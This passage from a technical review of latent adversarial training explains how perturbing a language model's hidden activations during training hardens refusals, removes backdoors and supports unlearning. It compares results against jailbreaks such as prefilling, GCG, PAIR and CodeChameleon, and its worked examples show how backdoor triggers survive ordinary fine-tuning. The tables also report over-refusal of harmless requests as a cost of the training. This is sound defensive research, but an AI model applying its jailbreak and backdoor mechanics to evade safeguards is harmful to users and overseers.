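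The attack leaves the benign loss at zero because the model answers the cooking question without the perturbation. The update changes that answer slightly, which raises the benign loss to $0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.04$. The total loss that training minimises falls from 3.51 to 0.71.

An untargeted adversary could also cut the refusal's probability to 0.10, but its objective doesn't reward raising the harmful answer's probability. It might leave the harmful answer at 0.03 and put the remaining 0.87 on gibberish. The first term of the defence loss would still be 2.30, but the second would be only −ln 0.97 = 0.03, compared with 1.20 under the targeted attack. The update would train the model to refuse again but would do almost nothing to make the harmful answer less likely.

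### Fitting the pattern to other training methods

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. It scores each answer by how much more likely the model makes it than a frozen reference copy does. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to remove backdoors, with this attack loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(r \mid x,\delta)}{P_{\theta^*}(r \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(c \mid x,\delta)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)}\right)$$

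The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The defence loss swaps $r$ and $c$. The benign loss applies the same formula to pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers, without a perturbation. With the probabilities in the table and $\beta = 0.1$, the attack lowers the attack loss from 0.69 to 0.45 and raises the defence loss from 0.69 to 1.02. Only the difference between the two ratios matters, so the adversary can also succeed by making both answers less likely, provided the refusal's probability falls by a larger factor.

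Unlearning starts from a body of text that the model should forget, so there is no pair of answers. The adversary tries to make that text easy to predict, and training tries to make it hard. For the gradient-ascent method, with $t_j$ as the $j$-th token and $t_{<j}$ as everything before it, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\sum_j \log P_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}, \delta) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = -\sum_j \log\big(1 - P_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}, \delta)\big)$$

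A third loss, $-\sum_j \log P_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ on unrelated text, preserves the model's other knowledge. Literal gradient ascent would increase $-\log P_\theta$ on the forgotten text, which has no upper limit, so training could go on damaging the model indefinitely. The loss used here on the forgotten text levels off. Once a token's probability is down to 1 per cent, it adds only about 0.01 to the loss, and lowering the probability further makes little difference.

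*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), a method from Li and colleagues, works on activations instead of predictions. It trains the model so that text on the forbidden topic produces a meaningless vector at a chosen layer. The defence loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in \text{forget}} \big\|M_\theta(t) + \delta - c\,u\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{t \in \text{retain}} \big\|M_\theta(t) - M_{\theta^*}(t)\big\|_2^2$$

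Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation vector at token $t$, $L$ is the length of the text, and $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed during training. The constant $c = 6.5$ sets the length of the meaningless vector. The second term, with weight $\alpha = 1{,}200$, keeps activations on other text close to those of the original model. The formula adds $\delta$ at the same layer, but in the experiments the adversary perturbed the activations just before it.

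The RMU adversary still minimises the prediction loss on the forbidden text, to find a perturbation that brings the knowledge back. Training moves the perturbed activations towards the meaningless vector, so the attack and defence losses are no longer opposites. The approach assumes that the model can't use its knowledge once its activations are near that vector.

| Training method | Data for the attack | Data for preserving other abilities |
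|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, untargeted | Harmful prompts with refusals | Ordinary conversations |
| Refusal training, targeted | Harmful prompts with refusals and harmful completions | Ordinary conversations |
| DPO | Pairs of harmless and harmful answers | Pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers |
| Gradient ascent | Documents to forget | Wikipedia text and ordinary instructions |
| RMU | Documents to forget | Wikipedia text |

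### The direct comparison on Llama-3

Sheshadri and colleagues compared untargeted and targeted adversaries on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024. The untargeted adversary's only objective was to stop the model from refusing. Both adversaries also perturbed the token embeddings, and training with either one took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone.

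The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and MT-Bench, which grades answers to open-ended requests. The attacks included undisguised requests and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to find strings of tokens that stop the model from refusing. The many-shot attack, which the researchers combined with GCG, fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying.

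| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.8 | 83.9 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 | 83.6 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| With untargeted LAT | 63.6 | 83.6 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 37.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| With targeted LAT | 61.3 | 82.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

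The first two columns are scores out of 100, and the others give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by an automated grader. The researchers estimate that in some cases most of the attacks the grader counted as successful had failed, so the true rates may be lower.

Untargeted training left general ability almost unchanged, while targeted training lowered MMLU scores by about two and a half points. The two methods defended equally well against direct requests and many-shot attacks, and nearly as well as each other against AutoPrompt. Sheshadri and colleagues describe untargeted training as comparable or slightly worse in most cases, but this understates the gap for PAIR, where attacks succeeded three times as often after untargeted training. The gaps were large for prefilling, where attacks succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time after untargeted training and 6.8 per cent after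 targeted training, and for GCG, where the rates were 7.6 and 0.9 per cent. Both gaps far exceed the standard errors, which were about two points or less.

The worked example suggests why targeted and untargeted training give different results on prefilling. Once an attacker has started the model's reply with "Sure, here are the steps", the model is past the point where it usually refuses. Its next words depend on how likely it finds the rest of the harmful answer, and training with an untargeted adversary does little to lower that probability. This can't be the whole explanation, because refusal training without an adversary did better on both prefilling and GCG than refusal training with an untargeted one. The untargeted adversary apparently undid some of the benefit of refusal training on those attacks.

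The researchers describe changing only the adversary in this experiment, so the defence step presumably still trained the model away from harmful completions. If so, the untargeted version used harmful examples too, and the results don't show how well training would work for a developer who had none.

### What each choice assumes

Targeted attacks require someone to know roughly which failure they want to prevent. Casper and colleagues, who were studying unspecified failures, left targeted attacks to future work and recommended them for "specific foreseeable failures."

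The developers' knowledge of the unwanted behaviour can be rough. To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used a general collection of harmful answers instead of outputs from the backdoored models. In their unlearning experiments, the adversary worked on documents, while the tests used multiple-choice questions. The developers did not need the trigger or the exact question, but they did know what kind of behaviour they wanted to remove. Some of the backdoors that Casper and colleagues planted made a model print a nonsense string. An adversary that pushes towards harmful answers would not be optimised to produce such a string. Targeted LAT may therefore still cover unforeseen inputs, but it covers unforeseen behaviour only when that behaviour resembles the chosen target.

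An untargeted adversary requires fewer assumptions about how the model will fail, but it does assume that the perturbations that most damage good answers also bring out dangerous behaviour. This may not hold, because a model can fail to refuse in countless ways, and many of them produce harmless gibberish. The approach also needs good answers for the situations that matter, so in refusal training somebody still has to collect harmful requests.

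### Aiming at harm without writing it down

Two papers from 2026 try to keep the adversary useful while specifying less about the failure it should cause. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) argues that a fixed target makes the adversary too narrow. Real jailbreaks lead models to comply in many ways, such as by playing a role, writing code or answering in another language. If every target is a plain harmful answer, training covers only that form of compliance.

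Their adversary needs harmful prompts but no harmful completions. It works with a set of $K$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$, usually 64. It adds each direction, scaled by a strength $\lambda$, to the activations at an early layer $s$, then measures the effect at a later layer $t$, averaged over a batch of harmful prompts:

$$c_k = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h_t(x;\, h_s + \lambda v_k) - h_t(x;\, h_s)\big], \qquad \max_{v_1,\dots,v_K} \big\|[c_1, \dots, c_K]\big\|_*$$

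The norm in the second expression is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It rewards shifts that are large, point the same way across prompts, and differ from one direction to the next. For example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

This objective does not refer to harm, but because a model normally refuses harmful prompts, a large and consistent change in its state should tend to move it away from refusing. In one run, 17 per cent of the outputs were harmful with random directions, and 67 per cent were harmful after nine steps of optimisation. Large shifts can evidently produce harmful answers, not just gibberish, without a target example. The defence step then trains the model to refuse under all the directions.

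Chen and colleagues compared this method with targeted LAT on three open models. The table shows the average harmfulness score of the models' answers across seven kinds of jailbreak (lower is better). It also shows results for CodeChameleon, an attack that hides requests in code, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model refused.

| Model | Training | Average harm score | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused (%) |
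|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| | Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| | Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| | Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| | Target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| | Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| | Target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

The CodeChameleon results are the best evidence for the narrowness argument. Targeted LAT barely reduced the harm from this attack, while the target-free method cut it by more than 60 per cent on every model. On Llama-3, this attack accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the two averages. The lower refusal rates are harder to interpret, because the target-free training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from the same benchmark, though not the ones used in the test.

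It is less clear that dropping the target caused the improvement. In a follow-up experiment on Qwen, the targeted adversary used one direction per round, while the target-free adversary used 64 or 512. The version with 64 well-separated directions did as well as the one with 512, which suggests that variety matters more than number. But nobody tested 64 directions aimed at 64 different harmful answers, which might have worked just as well. Chen and colleagues' formula for targeted LAT also has only one vector, whereas the original method optimises a separate perturbation for every token of the prompt. If they implemented the formula literally, their targeted adversary was weaker than the original. They also didn't include the plain untargeted adversary in their comparison.

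Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, leave out harmful prompts as well. They apply LAT to 66 statements like those in personality questionnaires. The model learns to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 that express traits like malice or sycophancy. The adversary looks for perturbations that make the model give the wrong reply. Since there are essentially only two replies, pushing the model away from one mostly means pushing it towards the other, so untargeted and targeted attacks are nearly the same.

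On Llama-3-8B, this resisted attacks almost as well as targeted LAT. Direct harmful requests succeeded 5 per cent of the time, compared with none under targeted LAT. For each of five other attacks, the two models' success rates were within one percentage point of each other. The personality-trained model also kept more of its ability. It scored 73.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.4 per cent for the original model and 45.8 per cent for the model with targeted LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't include a mathematics test in their comparison, so targeting may reduce ability considerably more than the small drop in MMLU suggests.

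When Le and colleagues reversed the replies, so that the model learned to agree with the bad traits and disagree with the good ones, the success rate of an attack called TAP rose to 38 per cent, from 26 per cent for the original model. The normal version of the training lowered it to 6 per cent. Le and colleagues also report that their model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but both their model and the targeted LAT model refused nearly all of a hard set of harmless prompts (97.3 and 99.6 per cent respectively).

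The method, which gives the adversary no information about harm, transferred poorly to Llama-2-7B. It preserved the model's usefulness, but GCG still succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the original model. Targeted LAT stopped GCG completely but lowered the model's score on harmless requests from 78 to 13 per cent. A more aggressive version of the personality training cut GCG's success rate to 16 per cent, and the resulting model scored 60 per cent on harmless requests.

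## Running the training: layers, perturbation size and stability

After choosing the losses, a developer still has to decide which layers to perturb, how large the perturbations can be, and how to keep the model useful. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training. Most published settings come from trial and error.

### The training loop

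One round of targeted refusal training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful completion.
2. Create a perturbation for each prompt at each chosen layer, with one vector per prompt token. It can start at zero or at a small random value.
3. Run the model, adding each perturbation to the residual stream when the computation reaches its layer, and compute the attack loss.
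4. Keep the weights fixed and move the perturbations one gradient step in the direction that lowers the attack loss.
5. Shrink any perturbation that is now longer than the bound: $\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min(1, \epsilon / \|\delta\|_2)$. With a bound of 6, a perturbation of length 8 shrinks to three quarters of its size.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, usually 8 or 16 times in all.
7. Keep the perturbations fixed, run the model with them in place and compute the defence loss.
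8. Run the model on a batch of ordinary requests, without any perturbation, and compute the benign loss.
9. Update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses, then start again with a new batch.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the unperturbed batch in step 8 was one of the keys to stable training. This batch also makes up most of the data. Le and colleagues report that earlier LAT work on refusals used 150,000 to 200,000 ordinary examples and only 500 to 4,500 harmful ones.

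The adversary perturbs only the prompt, the text the two completions share. This restriction also prevents the adversary from writing the harmful answer token by token. In unlearning, both steps use the same document, so the perturbation can cover all of it.

### Published settings

Two studies describe their LAT settings in unusual detail. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used LAT as a baseline for their own defence. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, used it to stop models from repeating private details, such as names and places, from the documents they process.

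Both studies trained *low-rank adapters* instead of the full weights. An adapter leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. At rank 64, which both studies used, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 524,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

| Study | Where the adversary acts | Bound | Attack steps | Length of training |
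|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, text classifier | Layer 3 of 24 | Several compared | – | – |
| Casper and colleagues, chat model | Layer 4 of 32 | Several compared | – | 10,000 examples |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, refusals | Embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Chosen by search | – | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, backdoors | Layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 | Chosen by search | – | 1,024 steps |
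| Assogba and colleagues | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6.0 | 16 | 500 steps |
| Duddu and He | Four layers, at about 20, 45, 70 and 90 per cent of the depth | 2.0 | 8 | 60 steps |

Casper and colleagues chose an early layer after trying LAT at different depths of their text classifier. To compare the layers fairly, they limited the perturbation at each one to the same fraction of the activations' size. Most early layers worked fairly well, and layer 3 worked best. This does not fit well with the main argument for LAT, which is that deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly. In their image classifier, they perturbed the output of the last block of layers. They also tried perturbing the vectors inside the chat model's attention mechanism, but perturbing the residual stream consistently gave better results.

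Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, and settled on four, evenly spaced. The same layer numbers fall at different relative depths in a model with a different number of layers. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, but 57 per cent of the way through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Duddu and He avoided this problem by choosing layers according to relative depth.

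Perturbation bounds are even harder to carry over between setups. Each perturbed layer has its own bound, and the residual stream carries every addition forward, so four perturbations of length 6 that point the same way can add up to a shift of 24. The best bound also depends on the model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* searched over layers and bounds for three classifiers and chose bounds of 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.5 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.5 for Pythia-1.4B.

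The size of the attack steps matters too. In that search each step was a fifth of the bound, so eight steps could easily reach it. Assogba et al. and Duddu and He both used an attack learning rate of 0.001. If these were plain gradient steps, sixteen of them would reach a length of 6 only if the gradient's average length was at least 375. The step size may therefore have limited these adversaries more than the bound did.

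### How large the bound has to be

Jermyn's example of a hidden switch shows the effect a poorly chosen bound can have. Suppose an activation $s$ is 0 on every ordinary input and 6 when a trigger is present, and the model behaves harmfully with probability $\sigma(4s - 2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The 4 is the outgoing weight, which sets how strongly the switch affects behaviour. The table shows the probability of harm for three values of this weight.

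| Outgoing weight | Ordinary input ($s = 0$) | Perturbation of 1 ($s = 1$) | Trigger, or perturbation of 6 ($s = 6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (before training) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1 (after training with a bound of 1) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 1/6 (after training with a bound of 6) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

An adversary that can add at most 1 to $s$ raises the probability of harm from 0.12 to 0.88. Training the weight down to 1 cuts the probability under this attack to 0.27, but the trigger still succeeds 98 per cent of the time. A developer who looked only at the 0.27 would wrongly conclude that the training had worked. With a bound of 6, the weight has to fall to 1/6 before the probability under attack reaches 0.27. The trigger then also gives 0.27, because it produces the same state as the adversary.

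Ordinary fine-tuning would not change this weight, because the gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies, which is 0 on every ordinary input. The adversary makes the activation non-zero, so training can change the weight.

Even a bound of 6 may be too small, because it limits the length of the whole perturbation, including changes to activations other than $s$. Suppose moving some other activation raises the loss three quarters as fast as moving $s$. The most damaging perturbation of length 6 then moves $s$ by only 4.8 and the other activation by 3.6.

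In any case, training can leave the part of the network that detects the trigger unchanged. If $s$ is a rectified unit, it equals $\max(0, u)$, where $u$ is a score that earlier layers compute. On ordinary inputs $u$ is negative, and small changes to it leave $s$ at 0. The adversary adds its perturbation to $s$ after this calculation, so no gradient reaches the detector, although training does weaken the link between the switch and the harmful behaviour.

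The adversary has to act after the detector and before the harmful behaviour, because small changes before the detector also leave $s$ at 0 and give the adversary no gradient to follow. Nobody knows where that is in a real model, which is a good reason to attack several layers. Current language models mostly use smooth versions of the rectified unit, so some gradient gets through, but it may be very small.

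### Keeping perturbations realistic

A larger bound on perturbation size also allows more activations that no input would produce. To limit this, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the unperturbed batch. They describe a single range for all neurons, so a few neurons with very large values could make it too wide to constrain the others. They don't compare results with and without clipping, so its effect is unknown.

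They tested a normalised distance. An ordinary L2 bound treats all activations alike, although some vary much more than others. The normalised version multiplies each number in the perturbation by the standard deviation of that activation in the batch. An activation with a standard deviation of 2 can then move twenty times as far as one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Normalising made no clear difference in image classification, text classification or text generation.

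*Whitening* also accounts for activations that vary together. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it when training Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. They found the main directions in which the activations vary and rescaled the space so that ordinary variation was equal along each. They then applied the bound in the rescaled space and converted the perturbation back to the original one.

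The model forgot less with whitening. When the prompt included a summary of the books, it scored 11.9 per cent on a measure of how much its answers reveal about them, compared with 3.9 per cent under the plain bound. Sheshadri and colleagues report a better trade-off with general ability, because LAT with whitening reduced ability less than the same unlearning method did without an adversary. But the MMLU score was almost the same with whitening (44.0) as with the plain bound (43.9), so whitening didn't improve on plain LAT. The researchers also introduced low-rank adapters in the same experiment, which may account for some of the change.

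Normalising and whitening both use ordinary inputs to set how far each activation may move, so the training could miss a hidden trigger. The switch in the worked example never changes on ordinary inputs, so its standard deviation is 0 and a purely normalised adversary could not move it. Casper and colleagues' version sets a minimum size for the allowed perturbation, which would let the adversary move the switch to some extent.

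### When training goes wrong

If the adversary is too strong, no change to the weights can overcome it, so the defence loss stays high and the model's behaviour doesn't improve. Sheshadri and colleagues had this problem with RMU, the unlearning method that trains the model to produce a meaningless vector at a chosen layer. When the adversary acted two layers before that one, the model failed to unlearn unless they reduced the bound on the perturbation. They got the best results when the adversary acted one layer before it. If the adversary is too weak, the attack loss hardly falls and the defence loss is close to zero from the start, so the model has little to learn from.

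As Jermyn warned, an adversary that acts too near the output can succeed without teaching the model anything useful. In the final layers, a perturbation at the last position of the prompt can replace the start of a refusal with "Sure". Developers would see attacks succeed within a step or two on every prompt, while the trained model became no better at resisting real jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layer 30 of 32, but together with three earlier layers.

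Numerical errors show up as a loss of "NaN" (not a number), and a single update with such a loss can ruin the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues say that handling these errors is also key to stable training. A likely source is the loss term $\log(1 - P)$, which becomes infinite when $P$ rounds to 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, and a successful adversary pushes the probability of harmful tokens towards 1. Computing this term at higher precision and skipping any batch whose loss is still invalid should prevent most of the damage.

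Training can also keep lowering the probability of answers that are already unlikely, which harms the model's other abilities. Duddu and He therefore drop tokens from this loss term once their log-probability falls below −5, a probability of about 0.7 per cent.

A loss of general ability is easy to miss because the safety scores look excellent. Assogba and colleagues measured four models before and after LAT. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The fluency score is another model's rating of how well written the answers to harmful requests were. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

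| Model | Safety under jailbreaks | IFEval | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 100.0 → 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 99.8 → 100.0 |

Testing only on MMLU would have missed most of the damage. Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score fell by less than two points, while its IFEval score fell by 55 points. Llama's near-perfect safety score is also less impressive because a model that writes badly broken text gives little harmful help. Qwen kept nearly all its abilities under the same settings but gained the least safety.

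These losses may come more from the configuration than from LAT itself. Assogba and colleagues' printed objective has no benign loss. It also rewards the model without limit for making the harmful completion less likely, whereas in Sheshadri and colleagues' version that reward levels off. If the code matches the formula, the training lacked two of the main safeguards. Sheshadri and colleagues found a much smaller drop in MMLU on the similar Llama-3-8B, though they didn't run IFEval.

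Duddu and He used a KL penalty, a smaller bound and far fewer steps, and reported that general ability fell by less than six points. But they measured it with two multiple-choice tests, which could miss the kind of damage that IFEval revealed.

### Making the training cheaper

The attack step takes most of the computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* estimates its share at about two thirds with eight gradient steps. That study tried to reduce the computation needed for both the attack and the defence. It tested binary text classifiers, mainly against GCG, which here appended ten adversarial tokens to the text.

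For the defence, the researchers froze the whole model and trained only a small edit to the hidden state $h$ at one layer:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + R^\top (W h + b - R h)$$

The matrix $R$ has 64 rows at right angles to each other, so $Rh$ gives 64 numbers computed from the hidden state $h$. The edit replaces them with $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$, which make up 0.0066 per cent of the parameters for Llama-3.1-8B.

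The researchers prove that editing only the last token, where the classifier reads its answer, is generally not enough, because attention in later layers carries the effects of perturbations at earlier tokens into the last position. On Pythia-1.4B, editing the last 20 tokens instead of one reduced GCG's success rate from 61 to 26 per cent. Editing a late layer worked much worse than editing an early or middle one, probably because the perturbation had already spread through the computation.

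They ran the attack's gradient search on a *surrogate*, a smaller copy of the model, and then applied the resulting perturbation to the full model. They built the copy by removing neurons from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and summing the absolute values over a sample of clean training data. A neuron scores highly if it is active and changing it would affect the loss.

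Removing the lowest-scoring quarter of neurons cut the computation per training step by about 20 per cent on Pythia-1.4B and raised GCG's success rate only from 26 to 33 per cent. Removing half raised it to 89 per cent, because perturbations found on a copy that small no longer worked well on the full model. The choice of neurons mattered as much as the number, since GCG succeeded 95 per cent of the time when the researchers removed a random quarter.

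The next table compares the two techniques together with full LAT on film reviews.

| Model | Computation saved per step (%) | GCG success, full LAT (%) | GCG success, cheaper version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 2 | 15 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41 | 10 | 26 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 31 | 14 | 33 |

The saving averaged 29.6 per cent but was smallest on the largest model, which needs the most computation. Peak memory fell by 57 to 74 per cent, which may be more useful to someone with a single graphics processor (GPU).

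Results on other tasks were mixed. On spam detection with Pythia, the lower-compute version was more robust than full LAT: GCG succeeded 8 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for full LAT. On a password-checking task with prompts of only 12 to 20 tokens, GCG succeeded 88 per cent of the time against full LAT and 52 per cent against the lower-compute version. An attack that adds ten tokens to such a short prompt may change the activations in ways that training did not cover. The researchers did not test chatbots.

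*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) drops the search for an optimised attack, so its method isn't LAT in the strict sense. The method adds random perturbations of a fixed size at layers that earlier tests had shown to be vulnerable, and trains the model to give its original response anyway. After 20 training steps, it blends the new weights with the old ones to limit the loss of ability. Random noise at a hidden layer gave no improvement in Kumari and colleagues' image experiments, which is a reason for caution.

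### The largest models and use by laboratories

The largest model in these LAT experiments is Gemma-2-9B, which has about nine billion parameters. Assogba and colleagues used it, as did Duddu and He. Computing requirements alone don't explain the limit. Each of Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT runs took less than 12 hours on a single GPU, and *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* describes attacks on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B that needed only four GPUs. It is an open question whether the settings that work at eight billion parameters also work at seventy billion.

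There appears to be no public report of an AI laboratory using LAT on a model it has released, though researchers at large companies have studied it. Ethan Perez of Anthropic is one of Sheshadri's co-authors, and most of Assogba's co-authors work at Apple. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI says the defences laboratories have in place include refusal training, monitors that check a model's input, reasoning and output, and activation probes (small classifiers that read the hidden states).

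*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published designs for production-ready probes that month. A probe uses activations that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation, and it doesn't change the model's weights or ordinary performance. But laboratories publish few details of how they train their models, so some may use LAT without disclosing it.

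## Defending against failures nobody has specified

The main evidence that LAT can protect a model against unknown failures comes from experiments that Casper and colleagues first published in March 2024. The experiments used only untargeted attacks and covered image classification, text classification and text generation. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper described the problem as a gap between the failures developers identify and the ones they do not foresee. Safety researchers want to shrink this gap and estimate how large it is.

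Nobody can test a defence against an unknown failure, so the researchers chose failures they knew about and kept them out of the defensive training.

### The common design

Each experiment had the same three stages:

1. Fine-tune a model on data that includes poisoned examples, which plant eight backdoors.
2. Fine-tune it again on clean data while adding one of three kinds of perturbation: random noise in the hidden activations, adversarial changes to the input, or adversarial changes to the hidden activations (LAT).
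3. Test the model on clean data, on failures that the second stage did not include, and on the backdoors.

In the two text tasks, the input attacks changed the token embeddings, so no model was trained on adversarially rewritten text. The researchers repeated the second stage with different perturbation bounds and tested several checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each run. This gave them many combinations of clean performance and robustness for each method.

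They compared the methods by their *Pareto frontiers*. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose training with input attacks produces checkpoints A, B and C, and LAT produces D. These numbers are invented:

| Checkpoint | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +4 |
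| B | −3 | +9 |
| C | −4 | +6 |
| D | −1 | +7 |

C is worse than B on both measures, so a developer has no reason to choose it over B. A and B form the frontier for input attacks, and the choice between them depends on how much clean accuracy the developer is willing to lose. D beats A but not B. One method *Pareto-dominates* another when its frontier is better at every point.

The area under the frontier reduces the comparison to one number. If the area starts at a loss of five points of clean accuracy, A and B cover $2 \times 9 + 2 \times 4 = 26$ units, and replacing A with D raises this to 32, or 23 per cent more. If the area starts at a loss of ten points, the same replacement raises it from 71 to 77, or only 8 per cent more. These percentages are hard to compare across tasks because they depend on where the area starts, and they are not percentage points of accuracy.

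### What the random noise isolates

Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor without any adversary, because models forget behaviour that training no longer reinforces. Adding noise might also help by making a model less sensitive to small changes in its activations. The random-noise baseline includes both effects, and its perturbations have the same length as those in LAT, so any difference between the two methods should come from the adversary's choice of direction.

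In a space with thousands of dimensions, direction matters a great deal. For a small perturbation $\delta$ of length $\epsilon$, the change in the loss is approximately $\delta^\top \nabla\mathcal{L}$. The largest possible increase and the typical size of the change under random noise are

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon} \delta^\top \nabla\mathcal{L} = \epsilon\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|_2 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^\top \nabla\mathcal{L})^2\big]} = \frac{\epsilon\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

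where $d$ is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, the adversary's effect is 64 times as large, and the noise lowers the loss as often as it raises it. Take the hidden switch from the earlier example, which reads 6 when the trigger is present. An adversary with a bound of 6 can move it all the way, while random noise of the same length typically moves it by about 0.09.

The baseline does not separate the effect of noise from ordinary forgetting. Separating them would require another model fine-tuned on the same clean data without perturbation. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), which trains language models to ignore known triggers, includes this kind of control, a model trained on the same dataset without trigger examples.

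### Results on images and text

The table compares LAT with input attacks. The percentages show how much more LAT improved the area under the frontier.

| Task | Failure tested | LAT compared with input attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 18 new types of attack | 68% greater improvement |
| | Patch backdoors | 68% greater improvement |
| | Natural-feature backdoors | 1.5% greater improvement |
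| Text classification | Adversarial examples written by people | 1.1% greater improvement |
| | Memorised wrong labels | 1.0% greater improvement |
| Text generation, Anthropic-HH data | Undesirable text | No clear difference |
| | Planted sentences | LAT better |
| Text generation, BeaverTails data | Undesirable text | LAT better |
| | Planted sentences | Input attacks better |

For images, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard classifier, for one pass through the clean ImageNet training set. The new attacks, such as warping the image or covering it with artificial snow, came from a collection that Kaufmann and colleagues built to test robustness against unforeseen adversaries. Casper and colleagues left out the collection's two standard pixel attacks, FGSM and PGD, because they were too similar to the attacks used in training. Every checkpoint on all three frontiers came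 from LAT, so LAT also beat random noise.

Four of the image backdoors used a small 64-by-64-pixel patch as their trigger, and the other four used a natural feature that already appears in some ImageNet photographs. Each trigger made the classifier give a wrong label that the researchers had picked at random. LAT's advantage almost disappeared for the natural features, perhaps because the clean data already contained them with correct labels. Any fine-tuning on that data would then teach the model to ignore the trigger, whatever the perturbation. The patches do not appear in clean photographs, so they are a better test of protection against something the training data lacks.

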